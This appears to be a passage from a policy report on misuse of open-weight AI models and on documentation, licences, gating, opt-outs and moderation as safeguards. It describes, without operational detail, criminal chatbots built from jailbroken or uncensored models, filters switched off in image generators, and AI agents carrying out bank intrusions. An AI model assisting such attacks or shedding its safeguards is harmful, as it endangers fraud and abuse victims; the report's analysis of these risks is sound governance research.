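| BadGPT, XXXGPT, EscapeGPT (2023) | GPT-3.5 | Closed service |
| Evil-GPT, DarkGPT, WolfGPT (2023) | OpenAI's Davinci models | Closed service |
| FreedomGPT (2023) | Llama 2 derivative | Open weights |
| WormGPT, "xzin0vich" version (2024) | Mixtral | Open weights |
| WormGPT, "keanu" version (2025) | Grok | Closed service |
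| Xanthorox | Several, including Gemini | Mainly closed services |

Open models were therefore convenient for these sellers but not essential. With downloaded weights, they didn't have to worry about a banned account, but they could also trick a closed model and use its abilities without paying for hardware.

The early criminal chatbots weren't very good. Lin and colleagues showed 83 people genuine and fraudulent emails. The participants recognised 78% of the phishing emails written by criminal chatbots, compared with 69% of ordinary phishing emails. The researchers left out the senders' addresses, which are often the best clue, and the models dated from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about phishing today.

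Machine-written spam did become common. The email-security company Barracuda, working with university researchers, estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam in its data in April 2025. Vipul Ved Prakash had been confident in 2023 that spammers would stick to cheaper methods, but he seems to have been wrong. Detectors of this kind estimate whether a machine wrote a message but can't identify which model, so nobody knows how much of the spam came from open models or how much money victims lost to it.

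### Malware and intrusion

The criminal chatbots of 2023 were even worse at hacking. Lin and colleagues asked nine of them for programs to exploit two known flaws in call-centre software. Of the 50 programs they got, 22 compiled and none worked.

By 2026 the tools were much better. In late September and early October, a hacker broke into South Korean banks and other lenders using ARTEX, a free Chinese program for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). ARTEX passes what it finds to a language model, which helps it plan and carry out the attack. It has no model of its own but can connect to ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

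The security company CrowdStrike linked the attacks to a single internet address and found that the hacker had left folders of files open to the public (CrowdStrike, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026; summarised in Coker, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, 2026). ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The hacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, with Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3, two models from other companies. GLM-5.3 is the open model whose hacking ability had worried American testers in September. The hacker asked Claude where to find Telegram groups that trade in Korean data.

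The breaches affected about 25,000 people at Shinhan Bank and 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) put the total at 68,000 or more across at least seven institutions. In October, neither the full extent of the breaches nor the hacker's identity had been confirmed. The files contained a CV for a 26-year-old from Guangdong, but the same person had earlier entered a date of birth that would make them 19.

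The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China, which investigated Chinese models, called the breaches "an early warning" in a report. The breaches certainly show how much one person can do with an AI agent, but they are weaker evidence about published weights, because the hacker probably never downloaded any. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike thought the requests to DeepSeek had probably gone through a reseller. Open weights could still have helped indirectly if the reseller hosted the model itself, out of the developer's view, but a reseller can also forward requests to the developer's own service.

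The banks' defences mattered too. The chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission admitted to parliament that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

Spies have used the same combination of tools. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks that used ARTEX, DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. The security company Deepwatch reports that in an earlier campaign in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, suspected Chinese state hackers used the open DeepSeek V4-Pro to reason about the attack and Claude Code to run the commands. When attackers use open and closed models in one operation, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the damage.

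### Sexual images and child abuse material

Image generators, which turn a written description or an existing photograph into a picture, are a separate technology from language models. Legislators have often cited the two together, as the senators did when they mentioned Stable Diffusion in their letter about LLaMA.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images and gets them removed, reported in October 2023 that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 they thought most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The foundation warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make as many images as they liked offline.

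In May 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. The authorities learned of him because Instagram reported his account for distributing such images, and he might not have been charged if he had kept them on his own computer.

Open weights mattered a great deal here because the main closed image services of 2023 filtered requests for sexual images, while people running Stable Diffusion could switch its filter off. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' judgement that open image models added considerable risk.

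A closed image generator can do the same damage if its owner permits it. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X then restricted the tool, whereas Stable Diffusion's developer could not restrict copies that people had already downloaded.

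Much of the demand for language models without safeguards is for sexual text. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched Hugging Face for models that would answer harmful requests. They started from 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored, followed the links between each model, the model it came from and its training data, and found 11,598 uncensored models. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored.

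This total is less alarming than it sounds, partly because about three quarters of the models were compressed copies of others. The most popular model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, was downloaded more than 19 million times. It is a general-purpose model that its developer never trained to refuse anything, and most people who downloaded it presumably wanted it for ordinary uses.

The researchers' evidence about services is more informative. They confirmed that 52 web applications used these models; 37 of the applications offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers classed all erotic role-play as malicious, though much of it is fiction for adults and is legal.

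Muah.AI, a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, reportedly offered scenarios involving child sexual abuse. Its basic models were uncensored versions of Mistral and Llama 3, renamed to disguise their origin. The service had rules against such scenarios and had begun removing them, but some users found ways around the rules.

Open models seem to have been important to Muah.AI, because a supplier of closed models could have cut off a service built around content the supplier forbids. But subscribers to the more expensive plans could also use GPT-4. Of the 52 applications, 71% offered at least one model that was closed or had its safeguards intact.

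### Harassment and privacy

Sexual deepfakes are also the best-documented form of harassment with open models. Evidence about abusive text is thinner. Lin and colleagues found HitlerGPT, a small open model that someone had fine-tuned on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. It answered nearly all of their 192 hateful prompts, while two ordinary models refused more than 90%. The test doesn't show that anyone used HitlerGPT against a victim. People who receive abusive messages usually can't tell whether a model wrote them.

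The South Korean breaches were a serious violation of privacy. The data stolen from Shinhan Bank included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits, and the financial regulator warned customers to expect phishing and loan scams. The privacy violation could lead to fraud, which the 2023 letter had listed as a separate harm.

### Military use

The senators' list did not include military use, which became prominent in November 2024. Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model with 13 billion weights. According to The Japan Times (2024), the six researchers came from three institutions, two of them part of the army's Academy of Military Science, and designed the tool to gather and process intelligence. They fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta said this broke its terms, but The Decoder's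 *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* noted that the company had little power to enforce them.

The ChatBIT researchers needed model weights to build the tool the way they did, but not necessarily Meta's, because Chinese developers were publishing models too. The month before the Reuters report, the Chinese military had issued a procurement notice for GLM models to run on an internal office network. A later notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber training facility and called for "intelligent attack", according to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The congressional committees that found these records did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

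Chinese military researchers have also used American models whose weights are private. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that researchers had trained military systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026).

### Misuse of closed models

AI companies have published far more detail about the misuse of their own closed models. In January 2025 Google reported that state-backed hackers were using Gemini. Chinese groups used it to research American military networks, and North Korean groups used it to research South Korean nuclear plants (Fortune, 2025). At that stage the hackers mostly wanted help with routine work. Later that year, Google reported that some had begun to experiment with AI-enabled malware in live operations. In February 2026 it described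 HONESTCUE, a family of malware that used Gemini to write code for its next stage. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale".

Anthropic has reported some of the most serious cases. In August 2025 it described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to target about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in that campaign.

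Safeguards and monitoring did not prevent these attacks. They did let the companies notice, close the accounts and warn some of the victims.

### Why is the record so incomplete?

A developer of open models can't write such reports, because it has no record of how people use the models on their own machines. The House committees found that even legitimate business use of open models was hard to track, since anyone can adapt and rename a model before building it into a product.

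Comparing the number of reports for open and closed models can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals misuse closed models 1,000 times and 10% of the cases become public, producing 100 reports. If they misuse open models 5,000 times but only 1% of the cases become public, there are 50 reports, half as many for five times the misuse. But if 10% of open-model cases also became public, 50 reports would mean only 500 cases. Nobody can estimate misuse from the number of reports without knowing the chance of discovery.

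Misuse of open models has often come to light by luck or through the users' own choices. The hacker in South Korea left files exposed, the ChatBIT researchers published a paper, and the sellers of WormGPT advertised. A careful criminal who avoids all this is much harder to find, so the scarcity of reports is only weak evidence that misuse is rare. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to rethink the risk if reports stayed absent was therefore a weaker test than it seemed.

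Other biases can exaggerate the problem. Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe, and a new AI-based attack gets more attention than ordinary password theft. AI companies also choose which cases to publish. Raw counts are not adjusted for how many people use each kind of model, so a popular closed service will produce many cases even if a tiny share of its users are criminals.

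Evidence from victims avoids some of these difficulties. A bank may notice a data theft regardless of which model the thief used, and analysts can count abusive images without access to the offender's computer. Such counts can show that a harm is growing, but to find out whether open weights contributed, investigators would also have to record which model the offender used and whose computer it ran on (the offender's, a reseller's or the developer's).

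## Can documentation, licences and gated access make open release responsible?

Hugging Face calls its approach to the risks of open models "ethical openness". Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Congress in June 2023 that it combines institutional policies such as documentation, technical safeguards such as staged releases, and community incentives such as moderation and dataset opt-outs (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face staff objected to an "all-or-nothing" view of openness and wanted more "levers of control" over how people share and reuse models, including model cards, licences that forbid harmful uses, and gated access. All three can help honest people avoid mistakes, but they do little to stop someone who intends harm.

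### Between fully closed and fully open

A few weeks before the LLaMA leak, Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) described six ways to release an AI system. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face and co-wrote the newsletter.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
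| Hosted | A website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or programming interface | A way to send requests from their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything used to make them | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

Gating is a separate choice from how a model is released, because a developer can restrict who uses a website, an interface or a download. Meta announced LLaMA as a gated download.

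More open release lets outsiders audit a system more thoroughly but makes it harder for the developer to control the risks. Ethical openness is an attempt to regain some of that control without closing the model.

### Model cards, datasheets and governance cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed model cards in 2019. Hugging Face, which Mitchell later joined, builds them into its site. Each card there is a page of text headed by machine-readable details about the model. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual sections as training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to get started.

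One developer described "a fine-tuned model for generating tweets related to Indian politics" in the section on uses. Developers of medical models warned in the limitations section that their models were not clinical diagnostic tools, and other developers warned that a model built on Google's BERT might have inherited BERT's biases. Such warnings can help a hospital avoid a dangerous mistake, but someone who wants to flood a social network with fake political posts can also learn from the uses section which model to download.

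A detailed card can also help outsiders judge risk, as the cards for gpt-oss and GLM-5.3 did for biology and hacking.

A datasheet does a similar job for a dataset. The dataset's creators explain why they made it, how they collected the material and what it contains. Meta put one in an appendix when it released OPT-175B. Developers who read a datasheet can reject unsuitable data before training on it, but a datasheet can't remove anything from a model already trained on the data.

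BigCode is a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow to build open models that write code. In 2023, it published a governance card, which describes how the project made its decisions. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the card's first section covers the project's organisation, values, decision-making and funding. The second covers consent from the people whose data the project used, privacy, and the model's release.

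*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) names the people in charge. One person from each company led the steering committee, and anyone in the community could join a working group. If a group couldn't agree, its leader would hold a further discussion, and the steering committee would break a tie as a last resort. An outsider who objects to how BigCode handled consent can find out who was responsible, but the card doesn't affect what people do with the model after downloading it.

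### How complete are model cards?

Liang and colleagues examined the 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. More than half of the site's models had no card, but those with one received 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to identify which sections each developer had filled in.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
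| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model and left out where it fails. Of those who filled in the uses section, only 8.1% mentioned misuse or unsuitable uses.

A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, and the models' weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with those of similar models. So the time required probably doesn't deter developers from documenting what they already know, though finding out how a model fails takes much longer.

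Nearly all popular models now have a model card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026, and safety-specific information for 376. But developers often wrote only a general disclaimer, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how they had tested it or what made its safeguards fail. Such disclaimers are of little use to a company choosing between two models.

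More popular models did not have better safety documentation. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a model card contained. The developer mattered more. Meta and Google used many of these terms, while Alibaba's Qwen team used few. This suggests that user demand is not enough to make developers document risks.

A smaller survey and a broader one found similar gaps. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90% of 100 model cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60% covered uses the model was not meant for. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used software to compile a list of components and documentation for each of 97,940 models on Hugging Face. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness.

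Training data is the biggest omission. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face name their training datasets in the machine-readable details, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

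The common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, let people use a model for any purpose. A Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, adds a list of forbidden uses. BigScience, an international group of more than 1,000 researchers, released BLOOM under a RAIL that forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Open RAILs otherwise let people use, change and share the model freely, including for business.

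Anyone who publishes a modified version generally has to pass the restrictions on. If a company fine-tunes BLOOM for customer service and publishes the result, the new model's licence must also forbid harassment, and so must the licence of any model that others build from it.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that generates licences restricting how AI models may be used. Every licence includes ten compulsory restrictions, and the developer can choose from 15 more. People created more than 300 licences with the website in 14 months.

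The share of models under licences with behavioural-use clauses rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024). McDuff and colleagues put it at 12.1% in 2025, counting the custom terms of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. If the two counts are comparable, the number of models under such licences grew from 41,700 to nearly 80,000, but their share fell because the total number of licensed models grew faster.

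Many open-source developers object to these licences because they believe people should be free to run software for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative's definition rules out restrictions on fields of use, so a model under a RAIL licence is not open source by that definition, even if its developer publishes everything. By contrast, PEReN, a French government centre that advises on digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licence "does not allow unethical usage".

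The licences also have legal weaknesses. Chae and colleagues point out that copyright requires a human author, so it may not cover weights, though courts have not settled the question. If copyright doesn't apply, a developer would have to rely on a contract, which normally binds only people who agreed to it, not someone who got the file from a torrent.

Some developers publish a list of forbidden uses separately from the licence. American courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, and a separate list can contradict the licence. For instance, Alibaba's usage policy restricts how people may use Qwen models, but the company releases most of them under Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights without such limits. The model cards don't mention the policy. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 that Chae and colleagues studied.

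### Do the restrictions survive, and does anyone enforce them?

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed popular models into the software projects that ran them. They judged that 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project broke the model's licence. Where a model had a licence written for AI, such as a RAIL, only 0.4% of projects kept its terms. Most projects used an ordinary permissive licence.

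The 35.5% rate depends heavily on how one reads the licences. The researchers assumed that an application must reproduce the model's restrictions even if its own code has a different licence. When they applied the European Commission's licence-checking rules to the same links, the rate fell to 3.2%, and with rules from an earlier study it fell to 1.1%, though neither set covers AI-specific clauses. A project that only downloads a model when it runs is arguably not distributing the model. Carelessness probably explains much of the rest, since the researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts.

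Those figures are for applications, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that licences also tended to become more permissive among models built from other models. This happened even with Gemma, whose terms require anyone who shares a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) classes any change from a RAIL to another kind of licence as a conflict, because the restrictions disappear. They may still apply in law, but an honest user who reads only the newest label won't know about them.

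A hosting platform can enforce a licence's restrictions. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a fine-tuned singing model of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Its staff cited a clause in the licence of a project that the model was built on, and argued that people were clearly using the model for political purposes. The licence was custom, but it worked like a standard RAIL in that a restriction on the original project also applied to a model someone else had made from it.

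The takedown worked because the model was on a site whose staff could remove it. The takedown is also an uncomfortable precedent, since the forbidden use was political expression. Hugging Face at first redacted the public record of the request. After press coverage, it restored part of the record and attributed the request to the rights holder.

McDuff and colleagues wrote that tools to track whether people obey the licence are "severely lacking" for models running on private computers. Software can sometimes detect that a project contains a model, but not that someone is using the model for harassment. Even a public violation may have no consequences, as Meta found with ChatBIT, the Chinese military researchers' tool. A licence is a more serious threat to a company with assets and customers in a country where the developer can sue.

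### What can a gate prevent?

To get a gated file on Hugging Face, users must log in and agree to share their username and email address with its owner, who may ask for more information, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. Approval is automatic by default, so anyone who fills in the form gets the files immediately. An owner who wants to check applicants has to switch to manual approval.

Access to a gated model goes to individuals, not whole organisations. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a rejected applicant can't ask again, and the model's owner can revoke anyone's access at any time. Revoking access stops further downloads, but the person keeps any files they already have.

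Meta granted access to LLaMA case by case, which was stricter than Hugging Face's default gate, but the weights still leaked within about a week of the announcement in February 2023. Solaiman had warned that month that gating downloads was "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because researchers share things with each other. The weights of Stable Diffusion also leaked in 2022, 12 days after Stability AI began offering the model only as a hosted service.

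Solaiman still considered gates a useful barrier, and a leak is less likely when fewer people receive the files. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, as in the earlier example, a developer who wants to keep the total risk below 5% can approve at most 51 people. That may be enough people for outside safety testing, but limiting access to so few gives up most of the benefits of open release.

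A gate makes more sense as a temporary measure. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners before publishing it. If one of them had leaked the weights, defenders would have had less time to prepare, but the model was going to become public anyway. A permanent gate around a popular model has to hold for years, and people may be able to get around it without a leak. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a forum user whose request for a Llama model had stalled was advised to download an ungated copy uploaded by someone else.

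### Do open developers disclose more?

In June 2023 Stanford researchers scored ten developers' main models against the European Parliament's draft of the EU AI Act (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, 2023). They chose 12 of the draft's 22 requirements for developers because they could assess these from public information. Each model could score 0 to 4 points per requirement, for a maximum of 48.

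BLOOM came first with 36 points, or 75%. Tech Brew (2023) reported that Google's PaLM 2 got 27, GPT-4 got 25 and LLaMA got 21. Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) reported that Anthropic got 7.

Open developers did best at disclosing their data and computing resources. EleutherAI, for example, got 19 of 20 points. Closed developers did better on deployment, where PaLM 2 got 11 of 12, partly because developers can more easily monitor models that run on their own computers.

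A week later, Delangue cited BLOOM's score to Congress as an example of "safer AI thanks to openness". That overstated the result. The researchers mainly scored what developers had disclosed, and they left out some of the draft's most substantive requirements because they couldn't assess them from outside. The draft was also not yet law. BLOOM's score is good evidence that an open developer can be unusually transparent, but it doesn't show that the model was safe.

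By 2025 several leading open developers were disclosing very little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, such as whether they disclosed their sources of training data. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, though tougher criteria may explain part of the fall.

Open developers' scores varied widely in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, and AI21 Labs scored 66, but DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26. Meta fell from 60 to 31. It had not published a technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

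The five open developers averaged 50 and the eight closed ones about 35. Without IBM, the open average would be 39, so most of the difference comes from one company. The kind of customer a developer sells to may affect its score more than whether it publishes weights. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, and one of them, Writer, is closed.

### Who benefits from documentation?

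Supporters of documentation can reply that its main purpose was always to inform users, not to stop criminals. Liang and colleagues describe model cards as a way for developers to tell users what a model does and where it fails. Most users are honest, and many harms happen by accident, for example when a company screens job applicants with a model its developer knew to be biased. Solaiman did not expect any single safeguard to be enough, and proposed combining documentation with filters, licences and other controls.

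Documentation also helps outsiders hold developers to account, even when it doesn't stop criminals. Blumenthal and Hawley could criticise how little Meta had written about preventing abuse because other developers had written more. When Google was late in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5, British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

This is a good defence of documentation, but anyone who makes it concedes the senators' point about malicious users. The defence also depends on developers being candid, and the surveys suggest that many leave out the information an honest user most needs.

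Chae and colleagues proposed a standard "safety card" to fix some of these problems. Developers would disclose which earlier models had shaped their model, how they had trained it to behave safely, and how it performed in realistic tests of misuse. They would also include standard lists of forbidden uses in licences written for open-weight models, so that the lists and licences no longer conflict.

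Such a card would help a company choose a model and check where it came from. But it would describe the model as released, and fine-tuning can make the safety results obsolete in an afternoon. Careful developers would write a new card for the new version, but the people behind Muah.AI presumably would not, since they renamed uncensored models to disguise their origin.

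## Can people opt out of training data, and can communities moderate models?

Hugging Face's ethical openness also relies on letting people withdraw their work from training data and letting users report harmful models. Both measures have worked in particular cases, but they mostly depend on the people affected finding out and complaining, and neither affects files that others have already downloaded.

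### How a programmer leaves The Stack

BigCode trained its StarCoder models on The Stack, a dataset of public code from GitHub first released in October 2022. The first version contained only code under permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse. BigCode took such a licence as a sign that the programmer was willing to share. But many programmers had chosen their licences before anyone trained language models on code, so BigCode also lets them withdraw their code, as *The BigCode Project Governance Card* describes.

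A programmer enters their GitHub username on the "Am I in The Stack?" page, which lists any of their repositories (project folders) in the dataset. A link opens a removal request on GitHub, which takes two clicks to send. BigCode checks that the request comes from the account that owns the repositories and leaves them out of the dataset's next version. It also keeps a record of the request so that the code doesn't return in later versions, according to BigCode's *Datasets*.

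BigCode reported these removals before training each model:

| Model | People or organisations removed | Repositories removed |
|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (2022) | 9 or fewer | 138 |
| StarCoder (2023) | 44 | Not reported |
| StarCoder2 (2024) | 91 | 1,561 |

*SantaCoder* (2023) reports that the nine people in the first opt-out round owned 299 repositories, but 161 of these were not in the dataset because they had no permissive licence. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* reports that BigCode removed 22,066 files for StarCoder2. That is about 0.003% of the 654 million files that BigCode scanned for malware.

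More requests came later. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats* counted 1,664 posts in BigCode's opt-out tracker by early 2026, though some may be duplicates or invalid.

These are small numbers for a dataset of this size, but they don't show that everyone else agreed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 programmers are in a dataset, 1,000 of them would object, and one in 50 hears about it. Even if every objector who hears about it sends a request, BigCode will receive only 20 requests, an opt-out rate of 0.2%, although 10% of the programmers object.

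BigCode's members also held interviews and workshops with 50 people in early 2023. Most felt neutral or positive about models training on their permissively licensed code, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. They valued knowing about the dataset and being able to opt out. This is useful evidence of what people think once informed, but BigCode recruited participants partly through open-data and Mozilla events, where support for sharing is probably higher than usual.

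Some people who opted out wanted BigCode to ask first or thought it unfair to use their work without payment. Others worried about legal liability or personal information in their code, or thought their code was too poor to train on.

### What opting out can't undo

Deleting a file from a model's training data doesn't change the model's weights. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* calls removing specific information from trained weights an open technical challenge. BigCode could retrain StarCoderBase without the file, but the original training took 320,256 GPU-hours, so retraining after every request would be impractical.

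BigCode also can't remove code from copies of the dataset that people have already downloaded. People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by 3 May 2023. The terms of use require them to switch to the newest version, but BigCode can't check what is on their computers. Programmers can also copy openly licensed code into their own repositories, and a request from the original author doesn't remove those copies.

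Even the official versions of a dataset can lag far behind opt-out requests. BigCode planned to update its dataset every three months, but the changelog in Hugging Face's *The Stack* gives 9 February 2023 as one deadline for requests and 29 July 2026 as the next, almost three and a half years later. BigCode released a second version of the dataset in between, with its own deadline. The 2026 update also removed repositories whose owners had left GitHub.

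The developer arborelia complained that Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1 with their code in it, although version 2.1 left the code out. They added that StarCoder2 had been trained on the older version, despite the rule that users must update. Another developer, valknight, asked for distribution to stop until their code was removed. The reply referred valknight to the opt-out form.

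Valknight's code had no open-source licence, which normally means the author keeps all rights. BigCode had excluded such code from the first version of The Stack but included it in the second. It continued to exclude copyleft code, whose licences require anyone sharing a modified version to keep it open, partly because it wasn't sure how the copyleft community felt about training. Programmers who had never given permission to use their code therefore had to ask for it to be left out, even though copyleft code was excluded automatically.

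Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* (2026) keeps this policy for a much larger dataset, drawn from 224 million repositories. The full version contains the files as they appeared on GitHub, including any email addresses and passwords left in them. In the smaller version meant for training, software replaced the personal details it could detect.

Many projects belong to a group, which makes it harder for one person to withdraw their work. In July 2026 a contributor to NixOS, an open-source operating system, wanted to remove their work from The Stack but lacked the authority to send a request on the organisation's behalf. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, the contributor argued that the project's MIT licence requires a copyright notice to accompany copies of the code, and that the notice disappears in training. Some replied that the licence permits use "without restriction", and others that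 they wanted models to become better at Nix, the project's programming language. One thought withdrawal was pointless because companies must already have trained on the code, but the contributor answered that future models might not be trained on it.

### Would opt-in or a machine-readable signal work better?

An opt-in system would exclude people's data unless they agreed to its use. In *Opt-out form*, a public discussion on The Stack's dataset page, a user who objected to the dataset thought BigCode should have asked permission. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face replied that many companies trained on people's code in secret and that an opt-out was a step in the right direction. The user called this a false dichotomy.

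Delangue was right that BigCode offered more than most developers did, since programmers can't withdraw their code from a dataset they don't know exists. But other companies' secrecy doesn't explain why BigCode couldn't ask for permission first. Asking would be impractical because there are millions of old repositories, and most of their owners would never answer, even if they had no objection. An opt-in dataset would therefore be far smaller and might cover some programming languages badly.

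Developers sometimes set different defaults for different customers. Heise's *Only with opt-out* reported that from 24 April 2026, GitHub would train its Copilot models on individual customers' use of the service unless they objected. The change did not apply to business and enterprise plans.

A signal that crawlers can read would spare people from contacting the maintainers of every dataset separately. The best-known is robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and a crawler that ignores the file can usually still download those pages.

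In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined about 14,000 web domains used in training datasets and found that restrictions on crawling had spread quickly in a single year. By 2024, robots.txt files fully restricted at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The restricted share of C4 was 45% when counting restrictions on crawling in websites' terms of service.

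The difference between 5% and 45% suggests that a crawler could obey every robots.txt file and still collect a lot of text in violation of sites' written terms. These figures measure the restrictions websites set, not how many crawlers comply. The new restrictions came too late to keep text out of C4, which dates from 2019.

Robots.txt does little to help a programmer on GitHub, because GitHub controls the file for the whole site. The user who objected to The Stack wanted something similar for individual repositories.

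EU copyright law gives some opt-out signals legal force. Since 2019 it has allowed people to mine text and data they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Research organisations can mine the material for scientific purposes even if the rights holder has opted out.

Website owners can opt out of training by putting a reservation in the technical header sent with each page. Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes large copies of the web, looked for these headers in a sample from 2023 and found the reservation in 115 of 19.7 million records, or about one in 171,000. Owners can also opt out in other ways, so the count doesn't show how many objected. But a developer who checked only for this header would have missed nearly everyone who did.

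### Who moderates models on Hugging Face?

Any logged-in user can report a model, dataset or app on Hugging Face. The user gives a reason, such as an ethical or legal problem, and the report opens a public discussion on the item's page, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The owner and other users can respond there. Reports about comments go to the company's moderators instead.

This lets outsiders see the complaint and the answer, but someone whose face is in a sexual deepfake may not want to draw attention to it by starting a public thread.

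Hugging Face's staff can respond by encouraging the owner to add a "Not For All Audiences" label, restricting who may download the files, disabling access while leaving the page up, or removing the item. They can also suspend the account. ConductAtlas, which keeps records of companies' policies, notes that users who disagree with a decision can send a complaint to the company's legal address.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual material involving minors, sexual content made without explicit consent, and models designed to break into computer systems. The company's *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasizes consent, including consent to how content represents people's identities. The policy is clearest about harmful content, but a model can produce content its uploader never shows.

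### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on posts from a 4chan politics board, and used it to run bots on the forum. According to The Gradient, Hugging Face first restricted access with a feature it rushed out in response. It soon disabled downloads completely. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* reported that more than 1,000 users had downloaded the model by then.

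In the public discussion on the *ykilcher/gpt-4chan* model page, one commenter wanted an access system like those for sensitive medical data. Researchers who apply for one such dataset must first pass a course in research ethics. A defender of the model asked critics to name a concrete harm that would be impossible with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words".

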